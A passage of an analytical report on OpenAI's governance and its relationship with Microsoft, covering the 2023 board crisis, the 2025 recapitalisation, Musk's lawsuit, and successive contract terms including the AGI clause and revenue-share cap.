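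On Friday 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. Four of its six members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and two outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They stated that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as board chair, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

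Microsoft learned of the decision that Friday, shortly before the public did. It had built OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software, but the non-profit's control worked as the documents described, and the board neither needed nor asked for Microsoft's consent.

Over the weekend Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and other investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. The board refused, and late on Sunday it appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as a second interim chief executive. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

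On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for all of OpenAI's employees.

OpenAI announced on Tuesday night that it had reached an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats.

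### How Microsoft had leverage without a vote

Microsoft's most effective move was its offer to hire OpenAI's staff. 700 people can rarely resign together, because few employers could pay them all and give them enough compute to continue their work, but Microsoft could. California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the board had no easy way to stop them from joining Microsoft. Without the offer, the employees' letter threatening to resign would have been much less credible.

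OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power and for money it had not yet received. The news site Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that much of the investment consisted of credits for Microsoft's cloud. Nadella did not publicly threaten to withhold either, and said he would support OpenAI whoever led it. But the directors knew that any new chief executive would need Microsoft's cooperation within days.

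Microsoft's licence also weakened the board. Investors are usually reluctant to let a company collapse because they would lose their investment, but Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology. Nadella may have exaggerated how easily Microsoft could continue the work alone, but his claim made it harder for the board to test whether he was bluffing.

But the employees had their own reasons for threatening to leave. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board never explained his firing to them in detail. They also expected to sell some of their shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a prolonged crisis might have ruined the sale. Microsoft made their threat practical, but it is impossible to know how many would have left.

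Microsoft's influence also had limits. Nadella could not get Altman reinstated by asking, and Microsoft ended the week without a voting director. Hiring the whole staff would have been expensive, and Microsoft would have had to rebuild products that OpenAI already ran. Messages disclosed in Musk's later lawsuit show that Altman consulted Nadella about the new board, so Microsoft had some informal say in its membership but no way to enforce it.

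Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives during the crisis that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. This view was defensible under the non-profit's founding documents. The directors could lawfully have kept Shear in charge of a company that had almost no staff but still held the model weights. They chose to settle because a laboratory without researchers or a willing supplier could do little for the mission. They had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the dismissal could only succeed if enough people were prepared to work for his replacement.

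### The observer seat

Nadella said publicly during the crisis that OpenAI's governance had to change and that he did not want surprises. When Altman formally returned as chief executive on 29 November 2023, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the non-profit's board.

The seat addressed Microsoft's complaint about surprises but did not change who made decisions. Microsoft could not have used it to prevent the dismissal, although a few days' warning might have let Nadella argue against it or prepare his job offer sooner.

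In March 2024 a law firm that OpenAI had hired to review the crisis concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, had caused Altman's dismissal. The firm also found that his conduct did not require his removal. He returned to the board along with three new independent directors. Microsoft gave up its observer seat that July, saying the new board had made enough progress that the seat was no longer necessary. Competition authorities were examining the partnership at the time, so Microsoft also had a reason to look more distant from OpenAI. It gave up little power, since its contracts continued and its executives could still speak to Altman whenever they wanted.

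### Why OpenAI changed its structure

After the crisis, OpenAI still had the need for money that had led it to create the capped-profit company. *The OpenAI governance transition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the old structure as somewhat arcane and unnerving to investors. In spring 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, part of which depended on OpenAI changing its structure.

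In December 2024, OpenAI first proposed a company in which the non-profit would own shares but no longer have control. Former employees, charities and Musk objected. In May 2025, OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan and announced that the non-profit would keep control.

Microsoft, which had to exchange its claim on capped profits for shares, was one of two outside parties that could hold up OpenAI's new structure. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* describes almost a year of difficult negotiations between the companies. Delay hurt OpenAI more than Microsoft because SoftBank's money was tied to the outcome. Microsoft could refuse to give up rights that stood in the way of the plan, although it could not choose OpenAI's chief executive.

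US states supervise charities to make sure that their assets still serve the charitable purpose for which donors gave them. OpenAI is registered in Delaware and operates from California, so the attorneys general of both states could challenge its reorganisation in court.

### The recapitalisation of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, which replaced its existing financial claims with a new set. It turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed its non-profit the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, both have the same mission.

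The restructure removed the caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that Microsoft, the venture capital firms, employees and the Foundation all received ordinary equity, whose value rises in proportion to the company's. Ámbito puts the Foundation's share at 26 per cent, below Microsoft's 27. SiliconANGLE (2025) valued the Foundation's stake at $130 billion and reported that the stake would grow if the company's valuation passed a certain threshold.

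Unlike Microsoft, however, the Foundation can appoint and replace every director of OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that it does so through special voting rights that only it holds. These rights do not depend on how many ordinary shares it owns, so it would still choose the whole board if new investors reduced its stake from 26 per cent to 10.

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, published hers in a statement, and Rob Bonta of California signed an agreement with OpenAI. The main conditions were:

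- The Foundation alone appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI Group.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation keeps a safety committee that can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must be people who do not sit on the company's board.
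- OpenAI must give notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.

These conditions are stronger than the promises Google made to DeepMind, which Google could withdraw on its own. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor can remove the Foundation's special rights by buying more of OpenAI, and the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. A benefit corporation's general duty to its mission is harder for outsiders to enforce. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over it, and normally only those who own at least 2 per cent of the shares, alone or together, a threshold Microsoft easily meets.

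The conditions are weaker protection against the Foundation's own directors. At the time of the recapitalisation, Altman sat on both boards, as did every other Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. As Foundation directors, they were therefore supervising decisions they had made as company directors. The condition requiring two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board does little to fix this, because two directors can ask awkward questions but cannot outvote the others.

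The OpenAI Foundation later added Paul Christiano to its board. He is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This gives the Foundation a second director who does not help run the company, in line with the attorneys general's condition.

The division of shares was more controversial than the division of votes. Mowshowitz, whose analysis Transformer summarised, argued that a fair exchange would have left the non-profit with more than half of the company. The non-profit had held the rights to all profits above the caps, and he thought these rights would be worth trillions of dollars if AGI went well. Their value depends on how likely that outcome is, which nobody can measure, so the dispute has no precise answer. The division of shares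 affected how much money the Foundation can spend on charitable work, but not who appoints OpenAI's directors.

### How Microsoft's share fell from 32.5 to 24 per cent

The joint announcement put Microsoft's stake at 27 per cent, which Microsoft valued at about $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5 per cent, according to the announcement as reproduced in TipRanks' *OpenAI says new definitive agreement strengthens partnership with Microsoft*.

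Microsoft's percentage could fall without its selling anything. When a company sells new shares, everyone else's shares become a smaller part of a larger total, an effect called dilution. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 shares before the funding rounds and Microsoft held 325 of them. For 325 shares to be 27 per cent, the total must be:

325 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 1,204

OpenAI would therefore have issued about 204 new shares, and the new investors would own 17 per cent of the company. OpenAI's two large funding rounds before the recapitalisation account for almost exactly this much. Investors put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, and agreed to put in $40 billion in spring 2025 at $300 billion. They received 4.2 per cent and 13.3 per cent of the company respectively, which left the older holders with 95.8 per cent and then 86.7 per cent of what they had before:

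32.5 × 0.958 × 0.867 ≈ 27.0

A larger round followed in early 2026. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. By March the round had reached $122 billion. Adding that to $730 billion gives the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI announced. Once OpenAI had issued all the new shares, Microsoft's part would be:

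27 × 730 ÷ 852 ≈ 23.1 per cent

The fall has been more gradual. Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27 per cent at the end of March. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), citing TechCrunch's reading of Microsoft's latest quarterly report, put it at 25 per cent in June and 24 per cent in September. Microsoft did not give a reason. Some of the largest investors had agreed to pay in stages, and issuing shares gradually would produce this pattern. The following estimates show this, assuming that Microsoft started at exactly 27 per cent and that nothing else changed the number of shares.

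| Part of the $122 billion already exchanged for shares | Microsoft's stake |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 per cent |
| $58 billion | 25.0 per cent |
| $91 billion | 24.0 per cent |
| All of it | 23.1 per cent |

Because Microsoft reports whole percentages, the amounts could be off by $15 billion or more. New shares for employees may also have contributed. Nairametrics reported that OpenAI had received about $11 billion of a possible $20 billion in its next round by 6 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That round will have a smaller effect, since even the full $20 billion would reduce a 24 per cent stake only to about 23.6 per cent.

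### What the smaller stake is worth

At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 24 per cent of OpenAI would be worth about $300 billion, more than twice the value of Microsoft's 27 per cent in October 2025. Nadella told investors on Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call that, even at the earlier valuation, the company had "roughly 10Xed our investment". These values are estimates based on what a few investors paid for new shares, and Microsoft could not necessarily sell its whole stake at that price. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reported that OpenAI had originally sought at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion but lowered its target as share prices in the AI sector fell.

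Microsoft's accounts do not show this market value because it uses the equity method, which US accounting rules prescribe for an investor that has significant influence over a company but does not control it. Each quarter Microsoft adds its share of OpenAI's profit to its own results, or subtracts its share of the loss. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* reported that OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025. Dividing that by Microsoft's 27 per cent stake gives the loss in the headline.

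Dilution can produce a profit under this method. If an investor owns 30 per cent of a company with $10 billion of net assets, it records its stake as $3 billion. If new investors then pay the company $10 billion for a fifth of it, the original stake falls to 24 per cent, but 24 per cent of $20 billion is $4.8 billion, so the original investor records a gain of $1.8 billion without selling a share. According to bubbles.town, Microsoft recorded $5.9 billion of net gains on OpenAI in the nine months to March 2026, mainly because of a dilution gain from the recapitalisation. Infobae reported a much smaller net gain of $207 million for the quarter to September 2026, and neither figure means that OpenAI made a profit.

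Microsoft now receives much more money from OpenAI, which is both its customer and its business partner. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, put this revenue at $10 billion in the September quarter, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total sales and more than it earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. The figure includes cloud services and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which Microsoft did not report separately. Microsoft must pay for data centres and chips out of this revenue. Still, its financial interest in OpenAI has grown while its percentage shareholding has fallen.

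### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, claiming they had broken a promise to run the laboratory as a charity. He withdrew that case, filed another in a federal court in California that August, and added Microsoft as a defendant in November. He argued that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI misuse charitable assets. He sought up to $134 billion from the two companies, including up to about $25 billion from Microsoft, and asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion.

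The case threatened Microsoft's shares in OpenAI as well as its money. Microsoft had exchanged its old claim on OpenAI's profits for ordinary equity in the recapitalisation, so a court order reversing the conversion could have put that equity in doubt.

Nadella told the court in May 2026 that Musk had never come to him with concerns about Microsoft's investments. He also criticised how the old board had dismissed Altman and said he had never received a clear explanation. His testimony supported the view that Microsoft was an outsider surprised by the dismissal in November 2023, but it did not settle how much influence Microsoft had over OpenAI's commercial direction, which was closer to Musk's complaint.

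A week later the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding. The claim against Microsoft failed along with those against OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was about timing, the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The recapitalisation stood, and its legality rested mainly on the attorneys general's decision not to oppose it.

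### A share listing and the votes

OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a share listing in June 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed a similar step, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). It later delayed its plans. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reported that by December executives were aiming for 2027 while they worked on safety concerns and waited for a steadier economy.

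The filing is confidential, so the voting rights of the new shares are not public. If the Foundation keeps its present rights, buyers would share in OpenAI's profits but could not elect or remove a director. US stock exchanges allow this. They treat a company as "controlled" when one holder has more than half of the votes for directors, and exempt it from some rules on independent boards. Anthropic's founders rely instead on their special share.

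A listing would dilute Microsoft's stake again but make its shares much easier to sell. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to 5 per cent of the enlarged company, Microsoft's 24 per cent would become 22.8. Microsoft would lose no votes for directors, because it has none. Selling the entire stake would leave its licence and cloud contract in place, just as Harbour kept its hold over Finch's compute after selling its shares.

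A listing could still influence the people who do have votes, because public shareholders can sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to pay employees in shares. In a memo quoted by Mint, Brockman, who is again OpenAI's president, told staff to make revenue the company's most important business metric. He wrote that they should accept the pressures of running a disciplined business but resist those that "get in the way of the mission". The Foundation's directors would have to decide which pressures those were. If the two boards kept their present overlap, all of these directors except Kolter and Christiano would also be responsible for the company's results.

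## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract: licences, exclusivity and the AGI clause

Microsoft cannot elect OpenAI's directors, so it relies on a contract to protect the business it has built on OpenAI's models. The contract covers which technology Microsoft may use, where OpenAI may buy computing power and sell its models, and how much of its revenue OpenAI must pay Microsoft.

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their contract several times, and most of the changes since January 2025 have given OpenAI more freedom. For years the contract contained an "AGI clause", under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights if OpenAI built AGI. The April 2026 amendment appears to have ended the clause.

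### Five versions of the contract

The terms in the table come from the companies' announcements, which summarise a much longer contract. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Research IP (intellectual property) includes the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and the models it builds only for research or internal use.

| Term | 2019–2023 | 21 January 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 27 February 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
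|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model licence | Covers some pre-AGI technology | Microsoft may use models in its products until 2030 | Exclusive until AGI; runs through 2032 and includes post-AGI models | No change | Runs through 2032 but is non-exclusive |
| Research IP | No public terms | No separate terms | Until 2030, or earlier if experts verify AGI | No change | No public terms |
| Cloud and sales | Azure is OpenAI's only cloud | API only on Azure | API only on Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | "Stateless" API only on Azure; OpenAI's own products stay there | All products on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
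| Compute | Microsoft is the only supplier | New Azure commitment; Microsoft has first refusal on extra capacity | OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services; no first refusal | No change; OpenAI may also buy elsewhere | Microsoft is the "primary" cloud partner; no mention of the $250 billion |
| Revenue share | No public terms | Each company pays the other | OpenAI pays until experts verify AGI, over a longer period | No change; sales through other clouds count | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft stops paying |
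| Microsoft's own advanced AI | No public terms | No public terms | Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others | No change | No new terms |

The October announcement that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently implies that the earlier contract had restricted it from doing so. Under the new terms, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which presumably limited their size. Microsoft described these thresholds as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. It has since trained models of its own.

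### How Microsoft lost its exclusivity

Until January 2025 OpenAI ran its research and its products on Azure. This gave Microsoft a guaranteed customer, but OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft built data centres. According to Ámbito, relations became tense as OpenAI's need for computing power outgrew what Microsoft could supply.

That month OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres, and NBC San Diego reported that Microsoft was losing its position as OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. In exchange, Microsoft received a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plan to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training (Microsoft, 2025).

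Microsoft's right of first refusal could discourage other cloud companies from competing for OpenAI's business even if Microsoft never used it. A competitor might spend months planning a data centre for OpenAI, then lose the business because Microsoft matched its offer. Microsoft gave up this right in October 2025 in a deal that committed OpenAI to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services. The companies did not publish a timetable for the purchases. If OpenAI spread them evenly from October 2025 to the end of 2032, when the model licence ends, it would spend about $35 billion a year.

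Microsoft controlled OpenAI's sales channels for longer than it controlled OpenAI's computing supply. Under the October terms, OpenAI could use any cloud for products such as ChatGPT and for API access sold to US national security customers. Other customers' API requests still had to run on Azure. OpenAI could develop products with other companies, but Azure had to host any that were APIs. OpenAI could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met capability criteria that the companies did not publish.

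The API rule became hard to apply in February 2026, when Amazon invested in OpenAI and the two companies planned joint products. On the day the investment was announced, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure remained the exclusive host of "stateless" APIs. A stateless API treats every request as new, so the customer must resend any relevant information from earlier exchanges. A stateful service stores that information itself, which suits AI agents that work on one task for hours. Azure would process any stateless request that an Amazon customer made to an OpenAI model.

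This wording left room for Amazon to host stateful services. The boundary was hard to apply, though, because an agent makes many separate requests to a model, and a company could store the agent's memory in one cloud and run the model in another. Lawyers could have argued for years about which cloud provider was hosting such a product.

The April amendment made the question irrelevant by letting OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, noted that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so the amendment formally permitted a change already under way. New products still appear on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to, but the companies did not announce how long this head start lasts.

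Microsoft's licence also became non-exclusive. PPC Land noted that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to Microsoft's cloud competitors. The exclusive licence had let Microsoft offer business customers models that Amazon could not. Microsoft can still sell those models, but Amazon may be selling them too.

In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue, a saving that grows with Microsoft's AI sales. Two days after the amendment, Satya Nadella said on Microsoft's earnings call that its AI business had passed an annual revenue rate of $37 billion, up 123 per cent, though only part of those sales would have counted towards the old payments. Microsoft also secured its income from OpenAI until 2030, whether or not OpenAI builds AGI.

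### What a licence to the weights allows

The October agreement left Microsoft with rights to the architecture (the design) of OpenAI's models, their weights, the inference code that runs them and the fine-tuning code that trains them further on new examples. With these, Microsoft can run and adapt the models in its own data centres without help from OpenAI's staff. A business that reaches the models only through the API loses access to them if OpenAI closes its account.

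The licence would give Microsoft time to find a replacement if OpenAI stopped cooperating, but it couldn't keep Microsoft at the frontier indefinitely. If the two companies fell out in 2028, for example, Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, could keep using the models Microsoft already had. Microsoft's engineers could fix faults, reduce running costs and adapt the models to particular customers. The contract would still entitle Microsoft to new models through 2032, but it might have to sue to get them. Meanwhile, competitors would release better models, and Microsoft's copies would lose much of their commercial value within a year or two.

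If OpenAI went bankrupt, Microsoft would be in a similar position. Under section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, when a bankrupt company abandons a licence to its intellectual property, the licensee can keep using that property for the rest of the term if it continues to pay what it owes. The section covers trade secrets, which probably include model weights that a developer keeps private. But it does not force the bankrupt company to carry out its other duties, such as building or delivering new models.

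Research IP matters most to a company that wants to replace OpenAI. Fine-tuning improves a finished model at particular tasks, but a much more capable successor normally requires a new training run. OpenAI's researchers know how to select the data, which experiments failed, and how to keep a run stable across many thousands of chips. In October 2025 Microsoft secured rights to this knowledge until 2030 or until an expert panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

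Press accounts of the April amendment reported that OpenAI would wind down its research transfers to Microsoft. The companies did not mention research in their announcement, so the timing and extent of the change are not public. If the reports are right, Microsoft would continue to receive finished models but would learn much less about how OpenAI made them. Its ability to continue OpenAI's work alone, which Nadella claimed in 2023, would then depend more on its own researchers. Microsoft's engineers would keep what they have already learned, but that knowledge would lose value because training methods change quickly.

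According to Microsoft's announcement, its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs "through 2032", but press accounts differ on whether it keeps any licence afterwards. If all its rights expire, Microsoft will have to remove OpenAI's models from its products by January 2033 or negotiate a new agreement. If it may keep the models it has already received, it will lose access only to newer ones. Microsoft would then have much more time to change supplier, and OpenAI would have less bargaining power in any renewal talks.

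### The revenue share and its cap

OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, though neither company has publicly confirmed the figure. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) lists this payment among the company's structural problems before a share listing, along with thin margins and continuing losses. A revenue share is especially expensive when margins are thin. If OpenAI sells $100 of services that cost $70 to provide, a $20 payment takes two-thirds of the remaining $30.

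The April amendment kept the percentage but limited the total. Press reports put the limit at $38 billion, also without confirmation. If every payment counts towards it, OpenAI will reach the cap after sales of:

$38 billion ÷ 0.20 = $190 billion

OpenAI will reach the cap before the payments expire at the end of 2030 if its sales average more than about $41 billion a year over the four years and eight months from May 2026. The table shows what happens at different levels of sales, assuming only payments from May 2026 onwards count.

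| Average annual sales | Payments without a cap | Payments with the cap | When OpenAI reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $28 billion | $28 billion | Never |
| $40 billion | $37 billion | $37 billion | Never |
| $60 billion | $56 billion | $38 billion | June 2029 |
| $100 billion | $93 billion | $38 billion | March 2028 |

If earlier payments also count towards the cap, OpenAI will reach it sooner, but probably not by much. According to leaked documents that TechCrunch reported and Ámbito cited, Microsoft received $865.8 million from OpenAI in the first nine months of 2025, or about 2 per cent of the reported cap. OpenAI's gross payments were larger, because this figure subtracts what Microsoft paid OpenAI under the old two-way arrangement.

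For a fast-growing company, the cap makes the payment resemble a debt. When sales are low, the total Microsoft receives depends on how much OpenAI earns. Once sales are certain to pass $190 billion, Microsoft can expect $38 billion in total, and faster growth only means it gets the money sooner. After OpenAI has paid that amount, Microsoft will benefit from further growth through its shares and its cloud sales.

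### What the $24.1 billion includes

Microsoft reports much more income from OpenAI than the revenue share alone could plausibly provide. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026) lists $24.1 billion from commercial arrangements with OpenAI. The $10 billion for the September 2026 quarter was about 66 per cent above that year's quarterly average. Microsoft discloses these figures because US accounting rules treat OpenAI as a related party, a company with ties to Microsoft close enough that investors need to see the dealings between them.

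The $24.1 billion combines OpenAI's payments for Azure services with its revenue share. Microsoft describes the total as "inclusive of revenue-sharing payments" but does not say how much those payments were.

Payments for cloud services probably make up most of the $10 billion, judging by the reported revenue-share percentage. If the whole amount were revenue share, OpenAI would have sold $50 billion of services in three months, far more than anyone has reported. If it sold $15 billion, the revenue share would be $3 billion and the other $7 billion would mostly be payments for cloud services. If it sold $10 billion, the revenue share would be $2 billion and the remainder $8 billion.

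Microsoft collects the revenue share at almost no extra cost, whereas cloud services are expensive to provide. At a margin of about 15 per cent, the full $250 billion Azure commitment would yield about $38 billion of profit, equal to the reported cap on the revenue share. The revenue share may therefore be worth as much to Microsoft's shareholders as the much larger Azure commitment.

OpenAI also pays some of its bills later. According to Infobae, it owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June and $7.2 billion at the end of September. If nothing else affected the balance, Microsoft received about $8.8 billion of its revenue from OpenAI in cash during the quarter and recorded the other $1.2 billion as money owed. TechCrunch calculated that the September quarter's pace would bring Microsoft $40 billion a year. That projection assumes that OpenAI keeps buying at the same rate, and it includes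 a revenue share that will end when OpenAI reaches the cap or at the end of 2030.

### The AGI clause

Most licences end on a date, but part of Microsoft's would have ended when OpenAI reached a certain level of technology. Such a term requires the parties to agree on what that level is, who decides whether OpenAI has reached it, and what each side then gains or loses. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement on these points several times.

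*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' public statements. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's website later explained that the non-profit's board would decide when the company had built AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover it. Microsoft's rights to the most valuable technology therefore depended on the board's judgement.

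The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI very differently. Under this agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. Because OpenAI then capped its investors' returns, this definition ensured that they could not lose their rights until OpenAI had a system able to generate everything it owed them.

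Wired reported in June 2025 that the contract contained both tests. OpenAI's board could decide alone that the company had met the charter's definition, but Microsoft had to approve any claim that it had passed the profit test. Neither company published the wording.

The October 2025 agreement kept the clause but reduced what Microsoft could lose under it. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Verification would end the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence, its access to research and OpenAI's revenue payments. Microsoft would keep the right to use OpenAI's models through 2032, including those built after AGI, whereas the clause could previously have denied it AGI altogether.

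In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI made the revenue share payable through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's exclusivity had also ended, so it no longer depended on whether AGI was declared. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge agreed. The companies did not mention AGI in the announcement, so this is an inference, but it is well supported for the licence and the payments. Any rights Microsoft still has to OpenAI's research could in principle end when the panel verifies AGI.

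### The case for a capability threshold

The clause may look eccentric in a commercial contract, but the reasoning behind it was coherent:

1. AGI would give whoever controls it far more wealth and power than any earlier product.
2. An organisation with a duty to humanity should control it, and not a company that answers to its shareholders.
3. A laboratory cannot build AGI without a large company's money, and that company will want rights to the technology in return.
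4. The laboratory and the company can tell when AGI has arrived.

If all of these are true, the laboratory should sell rights to its early technology but not to AGI. The investor gets useful products while it waits, and a contract signed years earlier does not take control of AGI away from the public.

OpenAI's history supports the claim about money. Donations could not pay for its compute, and Microsoft committed $13 billion with the clause in place. The claim about the value of AGI follows almost directly from the charter's definition, since most of the world's income comes from work. But competition between developers could spread the gains widely, and the first developer to build AGI might not stay ahead for long.

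It is less obvious that ending Microsoft's rights would put AGI in the service of humanity, because control would pass to OpenAI and the outcome would depend on how its directors behaved. The financial argument was stronger under the old capped-profit structure, when the non-profit was due to receive everything above the caps. After October 2025, if a declaration had ended a $10 billion annual payment to Microsoft, the gain would have been shared among all of OpenAI's shareholders. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake would have entitled it to $2.6 billion, and Microsoft would have recovered $2.7 billion through its 27 per cent. Most of the rest would have gone to other investors and employees.

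The most troublesome assumption is that everyone can tell when AGI has arrived. Lawyers could argue over almost every word of the charter's definition. "Most economically valuable work" might mean most jobs, most tasks or most wages, and it might or might not include physical work such as nursing and construction. A system might "outperform" people by doing better work, or by doing slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price. These ambiguities matter more in a contract than in a mission statement because they could decide who receives billions of dollars.

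A legal threshold can turn gradual technical progress into a sudden contractual change. Customers may barely notice the difference between a model that can do 49 per cent of valuable work and a successor that can do 51 per cent, but under the October terms the successor could have ended the revenue share on everything OpenAI sold.

OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early. If it had annual sales of $60 billion, a successful declaration would have saved it $12 billion a year, and even an implied threat to declare could have helped it in negotiations. Microsoft had the opposite incentive. If the profit test required Microsoft's approval, the company could delay a decision for as long as the payments were worth more to it than a good relationship with OpenAI.

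Several considerations could have led OpenAI to delay declaring that it had built AGI. It still needed Microsoft's data centres, and a declaration might have started a lawsuit with its main supplier. It would also have attracted the attention of governments. OpenAI's incentives to declare or wait depended on its finances and its relations with Microsoft, which have little to do with what a model can do.

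The expert panel addressed only part of this problem. It could reject a premature claim, which protected Microsoft, but under the published terms it acted only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it had nothing to verify if OpenAI built AGI and chose not to announce it. The companies did not announce who the experts were or how they would choose them, and the panel's independence would have depended heavily on both. A standing panel that tested each new model against published criteria would have been harder to manipulate, but it would have needed access to OpenAI's most secret work.

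### A model that passes every benchmark but earns little

Suppose OpenAI releases a model in 2028 that beats human professionals on every published benchmark, but sells only $5 billion of access to it in a year. Whether the model is AGI depends on why sales are low.

The benchmarks may leave out much of what people do at work. A model may answer legal questions better than a lawyer but lose track of a case that lasts six months, or fail to detect that a client is withholding something. Such a model would not meet the charter's definition, and an expert panel would be right to reject a declaration of AGI based on its scores.

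The model might instead do the work very well while customers adopt it slowly. Hospitals and banks take years to change their procedures, and regulators may require a person to approve each decision. The charter's definition concerns the quality of the system's work, so this model could qualify before it earned much. The profit test is harder to apply because its reported wording refers to systems with the "ability" to generate about $100 billion. OpenAI could argue that the profits would come later, and Microsoft could reply that nobody knows whether a system has that ability until customers start paying.

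Competition could also keep sales low. If four other developers sell equally capable models, customers will choose the cheapest, and prices may fall close to the cost of running the models. The public would benefit enormously while OpenAI earned very little profit. The model would then meet the charter's definition but probably fail the profit test, although the same model might have passed if OpenAI had been the only seller.

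A popular chatbot could also pass the profit test without outperforming people at most jobs, if it earned $100 billion in profit over time from subscriptions and advertising. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it depends on prices and competitors as well as on capability.

OpenAI could have had a strong reason to declare AGI on the basis of this poorly selling model. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's share of the model's sales would have been only $1 billion a year, but verification of the declaration would also have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft on ChatGPT and everything else. The reward for declaring AGI therefore depended on OpenAI's total sales and had little to do with the new model's sales or abilities.

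Under the April 2026 terms, what OpenAI owes Microsoft no longer depends on whether OpenAI has built AGI. OpenAI keeps paying until it reaches the cap or until the end of 2030, and Microsoft may use OpenAI's models through 2032. A court can easily enforce these limits, but they do not keep AGI from Microsoft, which the original clause was supposed to do. Microsoft will have more than four years to sell AGI if OpenAI builds it in 2028, but will need a new agreement if OpenAI builds it in 2033.

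## Dependence on computing suppliers

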